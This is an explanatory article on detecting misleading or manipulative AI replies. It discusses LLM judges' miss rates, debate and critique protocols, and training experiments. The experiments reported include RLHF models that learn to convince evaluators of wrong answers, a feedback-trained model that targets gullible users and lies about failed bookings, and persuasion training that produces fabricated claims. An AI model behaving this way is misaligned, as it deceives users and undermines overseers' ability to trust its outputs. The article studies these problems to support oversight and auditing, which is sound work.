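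| Judge | Right category named | All ten described | No category named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% / 12% | 29% / 9% | 19% / 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% / 18% | 21% / 18% | 10% / 27% |
| o3 | 10% / 22% | 13% / 33% | 3% / 52% |

Naming the right category raised all three judges' F1 scores. Describing all ten categories gave only part of that gain. GPT-4.1 missed fewer cases with the full list than with the right category alone, but it flagged nearly three times as many harmless replies.

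Newer models and reasoning models were not consistently better. When no category was named, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. The reasoning model o3 missed over half of it, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of harmless replies. The researchers could also read the reasoning of another judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, which often rationalised manipulative replies as benign. GPT-5.4 was the newest judge in the study, so later models may have different error rates.

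The detectors were much worse at catching strategic vagueness, the fault most like the one in the savings reply, than their averages suggest. When the prompt named strategic vagueness, GPT-4.1 missed 23% of the vague replies. When it named no category, GPT-4.1 missed 96%, GPT-5.4 missed more than 99% and o3 missed all of them. When the prompt included all ten descriptions, GPT-4.1 missed 41%, but GPT-5.4 still missed 97%. A vague reply contains little that looks like manipulation to a reader who hasn't been told that vagueness is the problem.

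### What the labels measure

Some of the ten categories describe faults that can occur without any intent. One covers excessive refusals, and its test chatbot would not answer ordinary questions about pizza. Another covers insecure code, which a model may write because it is bad at programming. Srivastav and colleagues assign each category a "manipulation goal". For refusals, the goal is to protect an institution's reputation, but a refusal alone doesn't show that anyone had that goal.

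The problem is clearest in their case study of publicly available models, whose instructions the researchers had not changed. One model claimed that Nevada residents taller than 180 cm should avoid the keto diet. The researchers class this as disinformation, but a simpler explanation is that the model made up the claim without any purpose. They accept that training can produce such behaviour unintentionally, which makes "intention" a confusing name for it.

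In the main test, the researchers had told the chatbots what to do, so the operator did have a goal. That goal may not be visible in a single reply, however, because an honest assistant might also recommend a Mercedes. Even when the prompt named commercial manipulation, o3 missed 64% of these cases, and some of those misses may reflect reasonable doubt. Comparing many replies would make a fixed preference easier to see, especially if the auditor could measure goal-conditioned distortion, the change in how a system presents fixed facts when it has an objective.

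The annotators' performance suggests the judges were still missing something. The annotators' majority verdict matched the label for 38 of 40 sampled replies from the commercial category. They had the category's definition, as the judges did in the easier condition. But two of the three annotators also co-wrote the study and may have known which brands to look for.

The labels may also inflate the number of false alarms. A "harmless" label meant only that the researchers had not triggered one particular behaviour, so a judge could be marked wrong for correctly flagging a different fault. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that judges flagged plainly benign replies.

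### One bad reply in a hundred

The researchers' test set was about half manipulative. Suppose instead that 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are manipulative and that the judges keep the same error rates. If nobody names a category, GPT-4.1 catches 80 and misses 20. It also flags 19% of the 9,900 harmless replies, or about 1,880. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{80}{80 + 1{,}881} \approx 4\%$$

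| Judge, no category named | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 20 | 1,881 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 27 | 990 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98 | 2 | 6,534 | 1.5% |
| o3 | 48 | 52 | 297 | 14% |

o3, the judge with the best precision, misses most of the manipulation. Its 14% precision is based on a false positive rate rounded to 3%, but the average across the ten categories is nearer 3.5%, which would reduce the precision to about 12%.

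Naming the right category raises GPT-4.1's precision only to 8%. To still catch 80 of the 100 with half of its flags correct, it would have to flag at most about 0.8% of harmless replies, less than a twentieth of its rate in the test.

The 1% is an assumption, and the true share in real use would have to be measured separately. GPT-4.1's precision would be 32% if a tenth of replies were manipulative, and 0.4% if one in a thousand were. If a bank had told its chatbot to sell, the share of manipulative replies might be well above 10% for questions about fees. The error rates could also differ in real use, since the test used small models with deliberately obvious faults. Srivastav and colleagues expect real manipulation to be subtler and harder to catch.

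They conclude that the European Union's ban on manipulative AI assumes an ability to detect it that current methods don't provide. That is fair for a regulator who has only the replies, because a flag with 4% precision would be a very weak basis for accusing a bank of manipulation.

### A judge as a first filter

A flag that is too unreliable to support an accusation can still help a reviewer decide what to read. If she has time for 500 of the 10,000 replies, a random selection would contain about 5 manipulative ones, while 500 drawn from those GPT-4.1 flagged would contain about 20. If she read all 345 replies that o3 flagged, she would find 48. False alarms at this stage take up some of her reading time but harm nobody.

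A filter's misses are more troublesome because they are not spread evenly across types of fault. The reviewer might see that o3 had found plenty of false expertise and disinformation and conclude that the system was working. But going by o3's test results, she would never see a reply whose only fault was vagueness. She would have some chance of discovering this if she also read a random sample of unflagged replies.

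A second check could also improve precision. Suppose it catches 90% of the manipulative replies among the 1,961 that GPT-4.1 passes on, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 72 manipulative replies and 94 harmless ones, a precision of 43%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, but a second judge reading the same text may well make the same mistakes as the first. A reviewer who can read the account's terms has information that neither judge had, and can see that "a charge linked to interest" means 180 days' worth.

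## Experiments that help readers check what they are told

A reviewer with the savings account's terms can see what "a charge linked to interest" means without knowing why the chatbot wrote it. Researchers have tested several ways to give ordinary readers the same advantage. All of them examine a text's content, not the aim behind it.

### Checking one claim at a time

Automated fact-checkers usually split a text into short claims, search for evidence about each one, and judge whether the evidence supports it. The text's score is the share of its claims that have support.

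The savings reply makes five claims: the account pays a fixed 4.5%, £10,000 earns £450 a year, opening the account takes minutes, the customer can withdraw whenever she likes, and a charge linked to interest may apply in the first year. All five are true, so the reply scores 100%. Splitting the text into separate claims also hides part of the problem, because "withdraw whenever you like" misleads mainly by appearing next to a charge whose size isn't given. Similarly, the instruction to use only accurate arguments in the conspiracy experiments did not rule out arguments that were accurate but misleading.

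A high score also depends on the evidence the program finds. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a growing concern, also raised in earlier work, that propagandists may flood the web to influence what AI systems retrieve. If they do, the program could find plenty of support for a false claim.

### Looking for what is missing

Researchers have tried to detect omissions directly. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partially true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a report that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's census, which left out that the government would supply them. The method detects and rewrites such claims, but it learns from a dataset that includes a justification for each claim's rating. A new chatbot reply has no such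 justification, so somebody first has to find the missing fact.

*SEPSIS* (2023) uses the journalist's questions of who, what, when, where and why. The savings reply does fairly well on these, because it mentions a charge and when it may apply. But the customer needs to know how much the charge is, and the five questions don't cover the amount.

*RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading messages in public debate, tested what models could work out from a claim and its context. The models often matched the reference labels for how readers would interpret a message, and even what it was meant to achieve. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it did so by leaving out information.

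A check for missing facts would need at least the account's full terms and the customer's situation. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so the check also needs a rule for which omissions matter. One workable rule is to ask what the customer would get back if she withdrew after 90 days. Someone who has read the terms can calculate that she would get £9,889, while someone who has read only the reply will probably guess more than £10,000. A bank could put such questions to both groups of readers and compare their answers, without having to establish why the chatbot was vague.

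The method works less well when nobody can list all the relevant facts. If a rival bank offers 5% with no exit fee, the customer would want to know, but checking this account's terms would not reveal it.

### A button for checking health advice

A check helps readers only if they use it. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, reports a pre-registered experiment in which 477 people tried a health chatbot that gave them false information. The chatbot was either highly conversational or less so, and each style was tested with four verification conditions: no check, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a verification button that participants had to click before continuing, and a verification button they could ignore.

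McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants trusted the more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave absurd answers, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did.

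People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the compulsory button gives better evidence that checking itself made the difference. Because the chatbot's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether a button helps people tell true answers from false ones, or whether it would also make them doubt true ones.

The reason for the chatbot's appeal is less settled than the effect itself. The journal abstract attributes the appeal to a weaker sense that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, while an earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar emphasised the feeling of social presence.

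A similar button under the savings reply could do harm if it only checked claims, because customers careful enough to click would learn that evidence supported every sentence.

### Critics and debaters

A second model can raise a point that the first one left out. In *critique*, the second model reads the first one's answer and looks for flaws. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many experiments, researchers assign this model the wrong answer half the time.

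Some of debate's early success came from giving judges evidence they lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount that Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read. The gains shrank when the judge could read it too. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker models as judges, found smaller gains on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

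The savings customer is in that position because she has not read the terms. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an early experiment with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The chatbot obscured the fee in much the same way.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. The researchers recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true.

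In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy sessions, one copy argued for a single verdict, which was correct in about half the sessions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The table shows judges' final accuracy with a single adviser.

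| Single adviser's position | Judges who were right at first | Judges who were wrong at first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong | 49% | 19% |

Advisers who were wrong persuaded about half of the initially correct judges to abandon the right answer. The share was 60% among those with mainstream views. Debate reduced such reversals in the mainstream group from 22.9% to 8.6% of sessions, but three in ten debates still ended in a wrong judgement.

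The comparison also depends on how often the adviser is right. Combining the figures in the table, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing a wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability *q*,

$$\text{judges' accuracy} = 0.84q + 0.37(1-q)$$

This equals debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. If judges responded in the same way, an adviser who was right more often than that would leave them better informed than a debate. A reader choosing between the two therefore has reason to care how reliable the adviser is, and the adviser's aim affects its reliability.

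Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on obscure scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing, but did not improve after consultancy. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%.

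Debate helped less reliably when models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A bank can't assume that a cheap model will benefit from debate just because people do.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic improved the judge's performance over consultancy, and the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The other two pairings showed no benefit. The critic had no clear advantage in them, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony rather than check them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general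 rule.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. For the savings customer, a one-sentence critique might be enough: "The fee is 180 days' interest, about £222 on £10,000." She would need to confirm it in the terms, because critics sometimes invent problems, and a false warning could put her off a good account.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

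Something like the savings reply can also happen in debate. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater could leave a misleading impression while making only correct claims. The rules required the opponent to pick one claim to dispute, and none was wrong on its own. They added a question that the opponent could dispute instead: which answer is better, given everything said in this round?

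They found no such remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments with a false conclusion in which both debaters know something is wrong, but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that mathematicians can prove is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't say which.

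If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them faulty, and a judge checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the fault. A sound argument always passes her check and the faulty one passes 98% of the time, so she learns almost nothing from a pass. A fault is much easier to hide among other steps in a long retirement projection than in a three-sentence reply about a fee.

One theoretical reply, called doubly-efficient debate, requires debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with reasonable effort. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

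*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different roles for the two debaters. A *prover* breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know where its own argument fails, it can't do this reliably, and the estimator wins. The estimator doesn't have to find the fault, and it needs about as much computation as the prover.

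A drawback is that some sound arguments lose too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument that needs 1,000 independent steps to all be true is unstable. If each step is 99.99% likely to be true, the whole argument has a 90% chance of holding, but at 99.9% per step the chance is only 37%. Few judges could tell 99.99% confidence from 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in how their first version defined stability.

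*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) improves on the protocol for the same class of problems and proves that no other protocol for that class can do better using only black-box queries to human judgement. These are mathematical results about idealised debates, and they don't show how many practical questions have stable arguments.

### Where the aim still matters

The customer can look up the exit fee in the terms, whatever the chatbot was trying to achieve. When a specific question has an accessible answer, a reader who checks what the chatbot said has little need to know its aim.

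It matters more when she has to rely on someone else to check. If the bank supplies both the chatbot and its critic, it could instruct both to play down the fee. Economic models of competing parties suggest she would do better with a critic whose interests oppose the bank's, so she needs to know something about the critic's aim as well.

A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can win with true claims while choosing, framing and ordering them to serve another purpose. For example, a debate could correctly establish that the savings account has an exit fee while one side uses its turns to promote the bank's mortgages.

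In a mathematical model by Holland and colleagues, a debater shifts the probabilities it reports by too little to affect its chance of winning. Each shift conveys a little information about a matter the judge was never asked to assess, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose looking for discrepancies that persist across several rounds, since each one may be too small to challenge by itself.

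## Training experiments on what rewards do to truthfulness

A customer can check the savings reply against the account's terms and see that it is misleading, but she can't tell whether training made it so. Researchers can find out by running the training themselves. They choose the reward, keep a copy of the model from before training, and ask both versions the same questions. If the trained version misleads more often, they know that training on that reward caused the change.

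### When the score rewards looking right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces *unintended sophistry*, meaning that a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers although nobody wanted it to. In most earlier experiments, researchers told models to deceive, or trained them on deceptive examples or on rewards with known flaws. Wen and colleagues used a standard RLHF procedure and measured its effect on human evaluators.

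Their design separates three scores. *True correctness* is whether an answer is right. The *human rating* is whether a person with limited time thinks it is right. The *training proxy* is an automatic score used in place of the human rating, because paying people to judge every practice answer would cost too much. Training optimises only the proxy. If confident arguments raise the proxy and also sway people, human ratings can rise while correctness stays the same.

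The models had two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two possible answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of a set of automatic tests (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two separate runs. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward correlated with human ratings almost as well as one evaluator's ratings did with another's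 (0.59 against 0.63).

The 35 question-answering evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

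| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last row shows what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. They calculated it only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase reflects how convincing the wrong answers were. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

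Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions' arguments. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The evaluators' comments help explain what training changed. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and supported it with plausible quotations and statistics. Its faulty programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. Their logic was also more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, evaluators rejected a program from the untrained model that passed 58.3% of the full test set and approved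 one from the trained model that passed 26.8%.

To test whether the flawed score was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the proxies. For programming, this is good evidence that the same model could have learned to write better code but learned something else from the two-test score. The question-answering comparison is less clear because the reward for true correctness depended only on the chosen answer, not on the argument for it, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing.

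### How far the result carries

The models were small even by 2024 standards, with about 7 billion parameters each. A more capable model might more easily raise its score by being right, or it might argue better for wrong answers. This experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Three minutes is also much too short to read 5,000 tokens, and evaluators with an hour would probably have caught more of the invented quotations. But the people whose ratings train commercial models may have less time. Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced votes often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

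An appendix raises a further doubt about the question-answering runs alone. It lists the inputs to the model and the task-specific reward model during training, and neither includes the passage. If the training ran this way, the model couldn't look up the answer and the score couldn't penalise a made-up quotation, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to make up better ones. However, Wen and colleagues also describe arguments that quoted real fragments of the passage, so the appendix may be incomplete. The programming result isn't affected, because the model was given the whole problem. I would therefore put more weight on the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming than on the larger increases in question answering.

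### Feedback from users

Companies can also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users. This feedback is free, and it differs from evaluators' ratings because the model often has information about the user giving the rating.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this process. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds. They chose four situations in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating:

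- Users in therapy-like conversations wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage it.
- A booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the consequences.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

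These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers then varied the share of users who did. Each user had a short background that suggested either gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, or independence. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

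This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from the affected 2% of users. It is also hard to see in averages, because even if the model's behaviour towards those users changed completely, the rate of harmful replies across all users would rise by only 2 percentage points. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

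They also tried to prevent the harm by using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Similarly, a bank that removed false statements about fees from its training data but kept rewarding deposits could end up with a model that manipulates customers in another way. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data.

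When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They do not treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with real users. The researchers designed the feedback to reward harmful replies, and they describe the ratings in the first-time-behaviour task as unrealistic. They claim only that if a small group of users rewards harmful replies, a model can learn through training to identify that group.

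### What a positive answer is worth after training

Liang and colleagues measured how training for immediate satisfaction changed a shopping assistant's claims. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and could see only the prices of three products. The researchers prepared three versions of every scenario. The assistant's data for the cheapest product showed the feature as present in one version and absent in another, and did not mention it in the third. A second model then read the assistant's reply and classified what it claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

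| Feature, according to the assistant's data | Assistant claimed it was present, before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so we can calculate how often the assistant's claims matched its data. Before training, 73% of its positive claims concerned a feature that the data showed as present. After training, 39% did, compared with the 33% that a customer would get right by guessing, so customers should largely ignore the trained assistant's positive claims. Its claims that a feature was missing became rarer but no less reliable, and customers should still believe them. The data confirmed 75% of these claims before training and 79% afterwards.

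Training also changed which kinds of misleading language did the most harm. Liang and colleagues had a model label replies for four kinds and estimated how much each one reduced the value of the customer's eventual choice. The estimated reduction from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. The reduction from unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 to 0.53), and vague wording no longer had a measurable effect. These results are associations, and they depend on labels that human readers rarely agree on. If the estimates are right, paltering became the most harmful of the four, and it is also the one that a claim-by-claim fact-check is worst at finding.

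More than 80% of the trained model's replies earned the top satisfaction rating, so a company that looked only at ratings would have thought its product had become much better.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Competition can also supply a reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose the version they preferred. The simplest training method taught the model to imitate the winning versions. A variant called *text feedback* also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

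On average, the trained models won 53% to 55% of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o compared each text with its source and flagged possible faults. The table gives the share of texts flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Fault | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
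| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

When pitching a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. The model trained on winning pitches praised the case's "high-quality materials". The model trained with text feedback said the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

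The abstract reports larger-sounding numbers, including a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches per thousand, which is within the grader's own variation: when El and Zou repeated the grading, GPT-4o's figure for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%. The near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is far outside that variation, but disinformation fell in Llama's posts.

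El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that had only demographic profiles, such as age and income. Populist rhetoric and sales misrepresentation rose again on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not rise, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Whether competition rewarded falsehood therefore depended on the audience and the model, so the paper's claim that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong for these results.

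The gains in persuasion carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou did not test whether misrepresentations helped to win those comparisons, but so few pitches were flagged that misrepresentations can't have mattered in most of them.

### Training and prompting for persuasion

The largest experiment measured persuasion and accuracy in the same conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an automated system, whose accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

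One form of persuasion training used a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With two open Llama models, this moved opinion a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A different method trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

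The reward model added only about 0.6 points to the persuasive effect of commercial models. Developers had already trained these models heavily, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' drafts may have been too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. The developers' own training mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so they can't tell from this comparison which reward was responsible.

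Instructions had similar effects. Of eight prompts, the most persuasive told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 for a prompt that said only to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

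Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of opinion change, and the number of claims statistically explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between experimental conditions. Tailoring arguments to the participant added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that falsehoods were a by-product of packing so many claims into these conversations, rather than the reason they persuaded people. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

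The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training produced an estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. These figures imply that a participant in the more persuasive conversation would hear about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7, with nothing in the conversation to tell them apart.

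### Persuasion experiments from 2026

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes later experiments with stronger training, which used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters only for how far they moved a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. On test cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also began to pressure the listener directly. Models trained against a neutral listener still used false information, but at a rate of 0.73, compared with nearly 1.0 for those trained against the stubborn one.

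This is a much larger loss of truthfulness than Hackenburg and colleagues found when they selected among drafts. Reinforcement learning changes what a model writes instead of only choosing among the drafts it already produces. But the experiments also used different models, topics and listeners, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training strength alone.

Persuasion training can work without fabrication. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models trained against a mixture of simulated listeners moved beliefs further than models trained only against listeners who updated by Bayes' rule. Case studies attribute the gains to presentation: the models stressed causal links, anticipated counterarguments and handled weak evidence more carefully, all of which an honest advocate might do.

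Outsiders usually can't retrain the strongest commercial models, so the evidence about those models is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same link between claims and persuasion in their 2026 comparison with debaters, but that doesn't show what the models' training had rewarded.

### Is there a recognisable signature?

These experiments don't reveal any consistent signs in the wording that would let a reader recognise training for approval. Wen and colleagues' trained model wrote more coherent arguments but less readable programs. The models in the persuasion games became pushier, while Williams and colleagues' booking assistant became subtler after its training data had been filtered. Sales pitches gained invented details, whereas the shopping assistant's most harmful fault was using true details selectively.

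Across these changes, models improved what the evaluator could see and neglected or falsified what the evaluator couldn't check. Programs passed the simple tests that people write and failed the rest, and the booking assistant lied about an error that users couldn't see. To recognise this pattern, an investigator has to know who judged the outputs and what information they had.

Without that knowledge, she can only use the difference in rates. The table compares four of the measured effects. The ratio shows how many times as often the trained version produced the outcome, which also measures how strongly one instance supports the conclusion that the output came from the trained version. The last column gives the approximate number of cases needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

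| Outcome | Before | After | Ratio | Cases needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant claims an absent feature is present (Liang and colleagues) | 11.8% | 67.9% | 5.8 | 10 |
| Qwen's social media post contains disinformation (El and Zou) | 1.66% | 4.79% | 2.9 | 500 |
| Wrong answer convinces an evaluator, task-specific reward (Wen and colleagues) | 41.0% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 65 |
| Llama's sales pitch misrepresents the product (El and Zou) | 2.28% | 2.60% | 1.1 | 36,000 |

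A single false sales claim is almost no evidence that someone trained the model on sales, because the model made such claims nearly as often before that training. The effect of training on the shopping assistant is large enough to detect from a handful of replies, but only by someone who has the product data and the earlier version of the assistant.

An auditor who found such a shift would not know whether training or a prompt had caused it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting a model could increase the number of claims it made and lower their accuracy, as using a reward model did. Liang and colleagues instructed commercial models, which they had not trained further, to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common. If the operator allowed it, the auditor could distinguish the two causes by removing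 the instruction and asking the same questions again.

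## Inferring an aim by comparing many outputs

In a *paired audit*, an auditor holds the facts fixed, changes one thing that might be causing the slant, and checks whether the answers shift in the direction she would expect from the suspected aim. The simplest version is to remove a sales instruction and ask the same question again. She can change the goal, the sponsor or the user. In the bookshop experiment, researchers changed the sponsor by choosing the sponsored books at random.

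### Separating error from slant

Suppose an auditor asks the bank's chatbot about 20 different accounts and finds one mistake in each answer. If each mistake were equally likely to make the account look better or worse than it is, 18 or more of the 20 would make it look better in only about one in 5,000 audits. Such a lopsided count is good evidence against random error, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has an aim, because a chatbot that simply repeated claims from a slanted brochure would produce the same count.

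To find the cause, the auditor has to change the possible causes one at a time. The table shows what she should expect if only one of them is responsible.

| Change | Random misreading | Slanted brochure | Sales instruction | Training on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ask about many accounts) | No consistent lean | Leans towards the bank | Leans towards the bank | Leans towards the bank |
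| Replace the brochure with the full terms | No consistent lean | Lean disappears | Lean remains | Lean remains |
| Remove the sales instruction | No consistent lean | Lean remains | Lean disappears | Lean remains |
| Use the model from before that training | No consistent lean | Lean remains | Lean remains | Lean disappears |

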